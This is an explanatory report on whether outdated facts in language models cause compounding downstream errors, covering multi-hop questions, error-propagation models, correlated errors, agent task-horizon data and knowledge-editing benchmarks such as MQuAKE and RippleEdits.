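# Do missed fact updates in language models cause larger errors downstream?

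## Missed updates and the facts that depend on them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pick up facts from the text their developers train them on. That text stops at some date, and the world carries on. Take a model whose training text ends in 2023, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom, and ask it today where the current prime minister's spouse was born. With nothing newer to go on, it will probably answer Hubli, in the Indian state of Karnataka, which is where Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty, was born. But Sunak left office in July 2024. Keir Starmer followed him and left in July 2026, and the British government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026) gives 20 July 2026 as the day Andy Burnham took over. Burnham's wife, Marie-France van Heel, was born in the Netherlands, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Andy Burnham's Wife?*

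Sunak's name appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a reader sees only the name of a town in India, with no hint that it rests on a fact two prime ministers out of date. This is a missed update, which means that a fact changed and the model does not use the change when it should, either because the change never reached it or because the model failed to apply it. Sunak is the old value of the fact and Burnham is the current value. "Hubli" is a downstream error, meaning a wrong answer or action in a task that depends on the fact without asking for it. The rest of this report is about whether misses like this one stay small or spread and multiply as the fact is reused.

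Researchers have used this chain repeatedly, and their examples have gone out of date. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used it with Boris Johnson as the old value and Sunak as the current one. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it with Sunak as the old value and Starmer as the current one. Starmer has since resigned, and Burnham is now prime minister (AsiaOne, *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns*, 2026).

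### Where a model holds a fact

A fact can sit in three places: the model's weights, its context, or an external memory.

The weights are the trained parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. What they encode about the office of prime minister comes from that text, which runs up to a date developers call the training cutoff. They have no row labelled "prime minister" that an engineer could look up and overwrite. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, an old model, when Sunak was prime minister, and warns that models may not know about later events.

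New models have the same problem with a shorter delay, because developers need months to train and test a model after collecting the data. OpenAI's o4-mini has a cutoff of June 2024, days before Sunak lost office, and came out in April 2025, when Starmer had been prime minister for nine months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026, six weeks into Burnham's term. Anthropic also lists June 2026 for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April 2026 for that model. From their weights alone, o4-mini should still name Sunak as prime minister, and the three newer models should name Starmer.

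Training data also contains little about the last few weeks before its cutoff, because people go on writing about an event long after it happens. Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for each model, one for the training data and one, the same or earlier, for reliable knowledge. A model whose data ran to August 2026 would have been trained on a month of text with Burnham in office and two years of text with Starmer in office, and could well still answer "Starmer".

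One way to update the facts in a model's weights is to train on newer text, which is expensive, and the result is usually released as a new model. The other way is knowledge editing, which changes the weights to replace one chosen fact. The editing literature writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit as a change of object, as in (United Kingdom, head of government, Starmer → Burnham). Ideally, an edit changes only that fact and whatever follows from it.

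The context is the text the model can read while it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far, any documents, and any pages a search tool has fetched. An update enters the context when a person types it or a search retrieves it. Adding an update this way is quick and easy, and space is rarely a problem because current models accept around a million tokens (word fragments), the length of several long novels. However, the update is lost when the conversation ends.

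Memory is an external store kept between sessions, such as a file of notes or a database of past conversations. It affects an answer only when software copies the relevant entry into the context. To update a fact in memory, somebody, or the model itself, must write down the new value, and the software must later retrieve it. If nobody deletes the old entry, the software may retrieve both. Zhong and colleagues built a similar method, in which the weights stay frozen and the model checks its draft answers against an external list of changed facts.

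A model's weights, its saved notes and the pages it fetches can disagree. An assistant asked this autumn where the prime minister was born might have Starmer as prime minister in its weights, Sunak in a note from an old project and Burnham in a news page it just fetched. Feng and colleagues call a clash between what a model learned in training and newer information a knowledge conflict. Much of the experimental work on missed updates creates such conflicts and records which value the model uses.

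### Three ways to get the birthplace wrong

The simplest failure is that the model never receives the new fact. With no search tool and no mention of Burnham in the conversation, GPT-6 Astra would reasonably answer "London", where Victoria Starmer was born, because it is reasoning correctly from an outdated premise. Giving the model the new fact should fix this.

A model can also receive a new fact and recite it, yet still not use it. Suppose the user pastes in an article about Burnham's appointment. Asked who the prime minister is, the model answers "Andy Burnham". Asked where the prime minister's spouse was born, it answers "London", where Victoria Starmer was born. One plausible explanation is that the first question matches the pasted text almost word for word, while the model can answer the second without recalling the prime minister's name, by going straight from "the prime minister's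 wife" to Victoria Starmer through associations formed in training. Sending the article again would not help. A knowledge edit can fail in the same way if it changes only how the model completes "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is". Zhong and colleagues therefore argue that an edit has succeeded only if the answers that follow from the changed fact change too.

Finally, the model can use the new fact and reason badly afterwards. It may get to Burnham and then to van Heel, but give the wrong birthplace for her. The Standard reports that she grew up in the Netherlands and Belgium, which a model could misread as "born in Belgium". It also reports that she has kept a low profile, so the model's weights may hold very little about her and it may guess. Neither error is a missed update, because the model did use the current value. But a test that marks only the final answer will score "Belgium"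 and "London" identically, and its designers may blame the update for both. Feng and colleagues guard against this by checking the model's written reasoning as well as its answer, so they can tell a failure to take up a fact from bad reasoning about a fact the model did take up.

A user without access to the reasoning can get part of the way with three questions:

1. Who is the prime minister?
2. Where was Andy Burnham's wife born?
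3. Where was the current prime minister's spouse born?

If the model gets the prime minister wrong, it probably missed the update. If it names Burnham but can't give the right place for his wife, it lacks that fact about her. If it answers both questions correctly but still answers London when the question calls her the current prime minister's spouse, it has both facts but did not combine them. This test can misclassify a failure, since a model's answers vary between runs and can be right by luck, but it separates cases that a single question lumps together.

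### Bridges, fan-out and masking

"Who is married to the British prime minister?" is a two-hop question: it needs two facts in sequence, and the answer to the first is the subject of the second. The United Kingdom's head of government is Burnham, and Burnham's spouse is van Heel. Burnham is the bridge, the intermediate entity that the question describes but does not name. The birthplace question has three hops and two bridges, Burnham and van Heel, but it has only two hops for a model that already stores "the current prime minister's spouse is Marie-France van Heel" as a single fact. A missed update does its damage at the bridge, because a model with a stale bridge recalls true facts about the wrong person. It might answer the birthplace question with Hubli, which is where Murty was born, not van Heel.

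The old value is still correct in some settings. Sunak is still the right answer to a question about who was prime minister in 2023, and he is still married to Murty. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an edit preserves facts like these, as well as whether it makes the changes that should follow. An edit that removed Sunak as prime minister but also changed his family would correct one error and introduce another.

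Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for the set of facts that must change along with an edited one, and "severity" for the number of facts in that set. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change many other facts, including the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city, whereas giving the musician Prince another sibling would change few. This report also uses "fan-out" for the number of later answers or conclusions that depend on one fact, including repeated uses of the same fact. If a hundred letters go out addressed to the wrong prime minister, the fan-out is at least a hundred, though only one fact about the world has changed. A change of prime minister has both high severity and high fan-out. *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* lists three more titles that go with the office, including First Lord of the Treasury, so missing one appointment makes four answers about titles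 wrong, and answers about the prime minister's spouse can be wrong too.

Some of the answers that depend on a stale fact come out right anyway, which is masking. The last three prime ministers supply examples.

| Prime minister | In office | Party | Spouse | Spouse's birthplace | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak | October 2022 to July 2024 | Conservative | Akshata Murty | Hubli, India | 2 |
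| Keir Starmer | July 2024 to July 2026 | Labour | Victoria Starmer | London | 2 |
| Andy Burnham | since 20 July 2026 | Labour | Marie-France van Heel | the Netherlands | 3 |

A missed update is masked when the old and new officeholders happen to share the attribute in question. A model that still names Starmer as prime minister correctly answers which party the prime minister belongs to. But it wrongly answers whether the prime minister's spouse was born in Britain, while a model that still names Sunak correctly answers "no", even though its information is two years older. Both models give the wrong number of children for the current prime minister, but the Sunak model would have been right in 2025. Feng and colleagues describe the same coincidence with a former US president whose spouse was born in the same place as the current president's.

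Masking limits the harm of a stale fact, because the person asking still gets the right answer. It also hides the fault from anyone who checks only the answer, and the fault remains for the next question. Masking is more common when a question has few possible answers. For example, two people share a political party far more often than a birthplace. Test designers often remove masking on purpose, which makes experiments harder to interpret. When Zhong and colleagues invented changes of fact for their main dataset, they kept only those that altered the final answer. That is sensible for testing whether a model applies an edit, but it means the test cannot show how often a stale fact would have done no harm.

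### Reaching, multiplying, mattering

"Do missed updates cause larger errors downstream?" is really three questions, and evidence on one of them settles little about the others.

One question is whether a missed update affects dependent answers at all. Transmission is the added probability that a dependent answer is wrong because the model missed the fact. If the model would have gotten van Heel's birthplace wrong anyway, missing the appointment did not cause the error. Measuring transmission requires a controlled comparison of the same model's answers to the same dependent question when it uses the current value and when it does not. Researchers can also look inside the model to see which prime minister it uses to reach its answer.

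Another question is whether the error compounds, meaning that one missed update causes several downstream errors, or that the chance of error rises with each further step, fact or day. An assistant drafting a briefing for an embassy dinner might wrongly start from Starmer, add the wrong spouse and biography, and save the briefing to memory, where next month's assistant treats it as settled. The error might also stop there, because the next step involves a fresh search or because the embassy's staff catch it in the draft. Single questions can't distinguish these outcomes, so tests need long tasks, conclusions that are stored and reused, or errors planted early and tracked through later steps. The errors also need to be counted carefully. Feng and colleagues, for instance, distinguish the first fact that a line of reasoning fails to use from the facts that fail after it.

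Experiments are a poor guide to how often missed updates matter in real work, because their designers choose facts that have changed and questions that depend on them. We need data from models in use on how many ordinary tasks depend on a recently changed fact, how often the model looks it up, and how often someone catches the mistake before it causes harm. A change of prime minister is probably a misleading example, because it is front-page news and any search will find it. When the Python library pandas removed its old function for appending rows to a table, an example Feng and colleagues also use, the change was not front-page news, and a model that missed it will write code that calls a function that no longer exists.

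## When one wrong fact should lead to many errors

Suppose an assistant works through a task in n steps, gets each step right with probability p, and cannot recover from a mistake. If mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes the task correctly with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, it succeeds on about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun used this formula in 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time must fail on long texts. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that some tokens matter far more than others. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, and argue that the error rate on the rest falls towards zero as the text grows. Their formula is (1 − e₁)^k × (1 − e₂)^(n − k), where k is the number of key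 tokens, e₁ the error rate on those and e₂ the much lower rate on the others. If a 100-token text has 9 key tokens, with a 1% error rate on those and no errors elsewhere, it comes out right 91% of the time, compared with 37% if every token had a 1% error rate.

They also propose that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the text length n, which would make the decline in accuracy slower than exponential. The 9% figure doesn't support this. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the decline is still exponential, though at a lower rate. A text of a thousand tokens would have 90 key tokens and be correct 40% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k, e₁ and e₂ together on one benchmark. They count factual claims among the key tokens, so a missed update would fall where an error does the most damage.

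### How often a task meets a stale fact

A missed update leaves a fact wrong before the task begins, so its effect depends on whether the task needs that fact. Suppose a share s of a model's facts about some subject is out of date, and a task needs k facts about that subject. If facts go out of date independently, the task needs at least one outdated fact with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Some of those encounters do no harm, because of masking. Let m be the probability that a stale fact alters the result. For a task the model would otherwise get right, m is simply the transmission, and 1 − m is the chance of masking. Each needed fact now spoils the result with probability s × m, so the chance of a wrong result is 1 − (1 − sm)^k. With s = 0.02 and m = 0.25:

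| Facts the task needs | Chance of meeting a stale fact | Chance of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

Masking cuts a small risk to about a quarter of its original size, but it helps less on larger tasks, because a task that needs 200 facts has many chances for a stale one to cause an error.

The values of s and m are illustrative, and both vary a lot. Most of what a model knows about the Napoleonic Wars will never change, while a tenth of what it knows about a fast-moving software library might be wrong within a year. At s = 0.1, a task that needs only ten facts has a 65% chance of involving a stale one. The value of m depends on the question. If a model still has Starmer as prime minister, m is 0 for a question about the prime minister's party and 1 for a question about the birthplace of the prime minister's spouse.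 Experiments on stored conclusions can measure m directly by correcting a fact and counting the conclusions that no longer hold.

The weakest assumption here is that facts go stale independently, because they change in groups. A new prime minister brings a new spouse in Downing Street and usually a new chancellor. Suppose facts go stale in blocks of five. A task that needs ten facts then depends on only two blocks, and its chance of needing a stale fact drops from 18% to 4%. Any task that is affected, though, relies on at least five stale facts.

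### Repair

The formulas so far assume that errors are never corrected, but agents sometimes notice that a draft is wrong or run a search that returns the right value. Suppose that at each step a correct state becomes wrong with probability q and a wrong state becomes correct with probability c. If a share w of states is wrong now, the share one step later is w(1 − c) + (1 − w)q. This share stops changing when as many states become wrong as are corrected, which happens at w = q/(q + c).

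With q = 0.01, or one new error per hundred steps, and no repair (c = 0), 10% of states are wrong after ten steps, 63% after a hundred and 99% after five hundred. With c = 0.1, a wrong state lasts ten steps on average, and the share of wrong states is 6% after ten steps and then levels off at 9%. The two cases look similar at first, so a short test cannot distinguish them. The ratio of repair to error also matters more than whether any repair happens, since at c = 0.001 the long-run share of wrong states is still 91%.

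A missed update makes repair harder because an assistant can correct its answer without correcting the source. Suppose a note in memory still gives Starmer as prime minister. Someone corrects the name in this week's briefing, but next week the assistant reads the note and writes "Starmer" again. If half of all steps go back to the note, q is 0.5 instead of 0.01, and even with c = 0.1 the long-run share of wrong states is 83%. Correcting the note would bring the share back to about 9% within forty steps, provided that conclusions already based on it are repaired as readily as new mistakes.

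### The same mistake every time

Suppose an assistant writes batches of 100 letters that each name the prime minister. One version has an independent 2% chance of getting the name wrong in each letter. The other has a 2% chance of holding an outdated name, which it then uses in the whole batch. Both average two wrong letters per batch. With random slips, a batch usually contains one or two wrong letters, and 13% of batches have none. With an outdated name, 98% of batches are perfect and 2% are wrong in every letter, so only this version turns one mistake into many. An outdated name is also easier to catch, because anyone who knows the right name will see the mistake in whichever letter they open, whereas checking five letters would find a random slip only about 10% of the time.

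Correlated errors also limit the benefit of retries. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and the attempts are independent, the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. But attempts by one model tend to make errors together. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting on competition mathematics, found that prompting each attempt to use a different strategy did not solve this problem. It gives the number of effectively independent votes as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and no number of attempts counts as more than 3.3. At ρ = 1, a thousand attempts count as one. A model whose weights hold "Starmer" and which has no other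 source is close to ρ = 1, since asking it again retrieves the same name.

Errors that repeat in this way are common, even in larger models. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen and Llama models trivia and science questions, drew 15 extra answers to each, and separated the errors that were the same every time from those that varied. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the varying errors became much rarer, while the repeated ones stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. A detector based on disagreement among the answers did no better than chance on the repeated errors. This is almost true by definition, because Tan and colleagues had selected those errors for showing no disagreement.

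Reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, has mixed effects. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, keeping the weights identical. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by 13 percentage points. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often and shrank by a factor of 2.7 the set of problems on which voting could make a difference. These effects roughly cancelled out.

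Polling several models helps only if they make different errors, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the trivia questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question on a multiple-choice legal test picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. Multiple choice inflates agreement because there are only a few wrong options to pick. But a missed update should look more like the legal test than the trivia test, because the old value is an obvious wrong answer that every model trained before the change has learned.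 For example, ten models whose training data ended in June 2026 should all answer Starmer.

A model's uncertainty also gives little warning that a fact is out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 3,511 questions about heads of government, team coaches, company chairs and owners. They scored methods on how well they separated facts that had changed since a model's cutoff from facts that had not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that look for wrong, uncertain or inconsistent answers scored 0.49 to 0.56, though the comparison slightly disadvantages them because a fact counts as changed whatever the model answers. A classifier they trained for this task on the models' internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93. If only a fifth of the facts could be looked up, the classifier would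 have found 63% of the stale ones, against 45% for a method that looks up the facts on which the model is least certain of its first token. The classifier can help decide when to search, but the search still has to supply the new value.

### A bound built from derivatives

The formulas above treat a step as right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) treat it as a vector of numbers that can be slightly or badly off, and calculate how much an error at one step can affect the last. They use the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how the output of one step responds to small changes in an earlier step. The matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change. An error at step 1 can reach step 3 directly or through step 2, so Li and colleagues multiply the norms along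 each path and add the products. To a first approximation, the total, ρ (not the correlation above), is the most that an error can grow by the last step.

If every step depended only on the one before, ten steps with a norm of 1.2 would amplify an error about six times, and ten steps with a norm of 0.8 would shrink it to about a tenth. Language models can read everything they have written so far, so an error can spread along many more paths. If the link between each step and every earlier step has a norm of 0.5, ρ as defined is about 19 for an error ten steps back, even though no single link enlarges the error. That is a worst case, in which the contributions from all the paths add up without cancelling.

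Their main result bounds the gap between a model's loss (its measured error at the final step) when it builds on its own output and its loss when someone hands it the correct earlier steps:

gap ≤ C₁ Σ ρₜεₜ + ½C₁C₂ Σ ρₜ(r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁)²

Here εₜ is the model's largest error at step t when the earlier steps are correct, rₜ is its largest error there when it builds on its own output, and the constants C₁ and C₂ limit how abruptly the loss and the Jacobians can change. The proof requires both limits to hold and the model to be a twice differentiable function of its input. It also takes the worst case over all possible inputs, which Li and colleagues approximate by the largest value in their dataset. Because the right-hand side contains the r terms, nobody can use the bound to forecast those errors from training results alone.

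The tests used three small models, Qwen-1.5B, Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to carry out textbook graph algorithms such as finding a shortest path among ten nodes. Over one to six steps, the loss gap and the bound both rose with the number of steps. The bound was about 8 times the true gap for Qwen, but between 100,000 and a million times for Llama and Gemma. It still ranked three training methods correctly on the Llama and Gemma models, so it may help engineers choose between methods, but it can't predict how many answers will be wrong. *HalluGuard* (2026), on hallucination (false statements that a model makes up), derives a simpler bound of the same type. If no step can stretch an error by more than a factor of σ, then T steps can stretch it by at most σ^T, and an error reaches that limit only if every step stretches it by the full σ in matching directions.

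Errors can also fade over later steps. Li and colleagues prove that a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained to fit linear or quadratic functions step by step ends up with norms below one, so earlier errors shrink and more steps bring it closer to the answer. This is natural because each step in those tasks is a correction towards the right value. On the graph tasks, training Qwen-1.5B to write out the steps instead of answering directly raised accuracy on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm from 53% to 73%, but lowered it on depth-first search from 71% to 55%.

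None of these tasks depends on a recalled fact, and the theory fits factual errors poorly. A derivative describes small changes, and replacing "Burnham" with "Starmer" is a large one. The inequality may still hold for an error that large, but its squared term then dominates and makes the bound very loose. The size of the error is also a poor guide to the harm, which depends on the question. After an outdated bridge fact, each later step can be correct given the one before it while the final answer is still wrong.

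Li and colleagues' training method lowers the norms, which makes later steps less sensitive to earlier ones. This is desirable when the earlier step contains an arithmetic slip. But when the earlier step is a newly supplied current value, lower sensitivity could also stop the correction from spreading. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Whether success rates on long tasks follow p^n is also an empirical question, which researchers have debated since 2025 using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR runs agents on tasks of known length, measured by the time a person needs, and reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. METR (2026) warns that this horizon is not how long an AI can work independently. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025),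 reports that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then halves with each additional 50% horizon, from 50% at one horizon to 25% at two and about 6% at four. This is p^n with time in place of steps. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicts 19 minutes, and METR had measured 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", which in the notation above means that c is near zero.

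Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis with a shape parameter κ. At κ = 1 the failure rate is constant, below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. Every model came out below 1, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and human workers at about 0.37. Hamilton read this as a sign that agents overcome problems along the way. Ord accepted the analysis in February 2026 and withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, putting the typical value for agents near 0.6. The choice matters most far from the horizon:

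| Task length, in 50% horizons | Constant rate (κ = 1) | κ = 0.6 (agents) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

We can't tell which curve is right from fit alone. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven models better and METR's logistic curve fitted seven others better. METR (March 2026) compared many alternatives and also found that several fitted about equally well. For Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, estimates from reasonable methods differed by a factor of 1.5 for the 50% horizon and a factor of 2 for the 80% horizon.

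A more basic objection is that the failure rate across a set of tasks can fall over time even if it doesn't fall within any single task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour for half the tasks and ten hours for the rest. In the first hour, 28% of attempts fail. By the tenth hour, nearly all the surviving attempts are on the easier tasks, and only 7% of them fail in that hour. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that METR's success curves cannot rule it out, and that even an agent whose failure rate rises during each task could produce the same curve.

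Repeated runs of a task give better evidence of whether an agent's failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs both succeed as often as a single run of a task twice as long, because the total time is the same. Two successes are less common than that if the rate falls during the task and more common if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no sign of a falling rate. The results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's first data release. The evidence was weaker in the later release, and the effect disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

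Even this test assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain continued to step 96. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop on Qwen and about half on gpt-oss. So a model can make errors early in a long task simply because the task is long, even if it has made no earlier error. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. This favours restarting from a checked value over relying on the model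 to recover, though it requires someone to have that value. Experiments that plant an error and track it through later steps test recovery more directly.

None of these curves fits missed updates well, because the effect of a missed update depends on which facts a task needs rather than on how long the task runs. A task can fail in every run if it relies on a stale fact, and is unaffected otherwise. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who found that in METR's data all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Most of this consistency probably reflects tasks that are easy or hard for the model. The horizon curves use only whether each run succeeded, so they cannot show how many of the repeated failures began with an outdated fact.

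## Experiments that write a new fact into the model's weights

Researchers can change a fact in a model themselves to see how the change affects the answers that depend on it. They choose a fact the model knows, replace it by knowledge editing or by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), and check that the model recites the new value. Then they ask questions whose answers should have changed as well. Unlike in METR's records of failed tasks, the researchers know which fact is at issue. If the model recites the new value but still gets a dependent question wrong, the update reached the weights but did not carry over to that answer.

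Most of these experiments use a handful of editing methods. ROME, from 2022, treats a matrix W in one of the model's layers (its successive stages of processing) as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject such as "United Kingdom", it forms a vector k, the key, and the product Wk carries part of what it recalls about that subject. ROME computes a vector v that would make the model name the new prime minister. It then replaces W, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, with

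W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of ordinary text, and its inverse keeps the change small for other subjects. The formula fixes the output for one key at one layer, so the answer about the prime minister's spouse changes only if the model uses the same key at that layer to produce it. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that a chosen set of existing facts does not use. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more precise one.

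### What the tests ask

Cohen and colleagues built a test, RippleEdits, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has 2,000 edits that add recent, real facts and 2,000 that add invented ones, such as London being the capital of France. Of the invented edits, 1,000 change randomly chosen facts and 1,000 change facts about popular subjects. For each edit, software generates six kinds of questions. The example below adds a fictitious sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, to the musician Prince.

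| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by rule have changed | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The model can continue from the new value | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The model can reach the edited subject from another one | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
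| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Other values of the same relation remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Facts the edit does not touch remain | Prince's mother is the same |

The first four criteria measure spread and the last two measure damage. On average, a recent edit has 21 questions testing the first four criteria, and an edit to a popular subject has 17. These counts roughly indicate how many answers one missed update can affect, but they include only questions that templates for 54 relations could produce within two steps of the edit. They don't measure how often people ask such questions.

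MQuAKE, a test by Zhong and colleagues, uses longer chains of two, three or four facts. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film and his employer, Pixar, is based there. Two invented edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the right answer becomes Beijing. The test has 9,218 chains with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes, which Zhong and colleagues found by comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023. Each chain's question is phrased in three ways, and the model succeeds if it answers at least one correctly.

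### Reciting a fact without using it

In 2023 tests, edited models usually failed questions that depended on their new facts. On MQuAKE's invented edits, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, recited 96.2% of the facts that MEMIT had changed but correctly answered only 7.0% of the dependent questions. On the real changes, GPT-J recited all the new facts after editing with ROME but correctly answered only 0.3% of the questions that followed from them, or 11.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. MEND did best, with 38.2% after written reasoning, but its score fell to 4.6% when Zhong and colleagues applied the edits for all 1,868 cases at once.

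Weight editors did better on RippleEdits because it includes easier questions. They averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the group of edits. They never scored below 86.8% on questions that used an alias for the subject, but their scores on logical generalisation varied widely. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for popular subjects, which have more related facts that should change.

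Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME and found the old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model either avoided answering, with text such as "unknown", or gave a wrong name or something irrelevant. A failed edit therefore does more than leave an outdated fact in place, and the error rate after editing overstates the harm of never receiving the update.

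In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced the unevenness to where a model stores its facts. They computed the gradient of the answer's probability for each of two facts, which shows how the weights would have to change to make that answer more likely, and measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The closer this was to 1, the better an edit to the first fact spread to the second, with a correlation as high as 0.85. But overlap in storage does not match the logical relations between facts. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and they tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. Edits made in one language barely carried over to questions in another. The evidence is correlational, but it explains how an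 edit can fail to update the facts that follow from it and still change others that should stay the same.

### Failures on facts the model already knows

Unedited models also fail many of these questions. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both underlying single questions correctly. MQuAKE allows a similar measurement for longer chains, because Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact. Before any edit, GPT-J correctly answered 40.5% of the questions in the invented-edit set and 34.3% in the real-change set.

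A perfect edit should therefore bring GPT-J to about 34% on the real changes. With ROME, it scored 0.3%, so 99.7% of its answers were wrong, and about two thirds of those would probably have been wrong even with a perfect edit. The remaining 34 percentage points are an estimate of transmission, assuming that the new chains are as hard as the old ones. GPT-J scored 85.9% on the same questions with Zhong and colleagues' method, which takes a question one step at a time and checks each step against an external list of changes.

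Success on two-hop questions about known facts can also mislead, because a model may be recalling a memorised answer instead of combining facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that the answer may have appeared in the model's training text. Editing the fact of who is prime minister leaves that memorised answer in place.

### The two-hop curse

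Balesni and colleagues ruled out such shortcuts by inventing people and cities. They made 693 chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay; Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question (where the first person's spouse was born), answered both with and without written-out steps, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. With 30 phrasings of each item, this came to 68,580 question-and-answer pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this data and then asked them the two-hop questions for the 243 chains.

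All four models recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. This result became known as the two-hop curse.

Balesni and colleagues tried two ways to raise accuracy without written steps, and both failed. A model has to look up Russ's spouse before it can look up the spouse's birthplace, so they trained facts of the first kind into the early layers and facts of the second kind into later ones. They also rewarded the model during training for internally representing the intermediate answer, here the spouse. If storage order had been the only obstacle, accuracy should have been near 50% from the start, because about half the facts should have been in the right order by chance.

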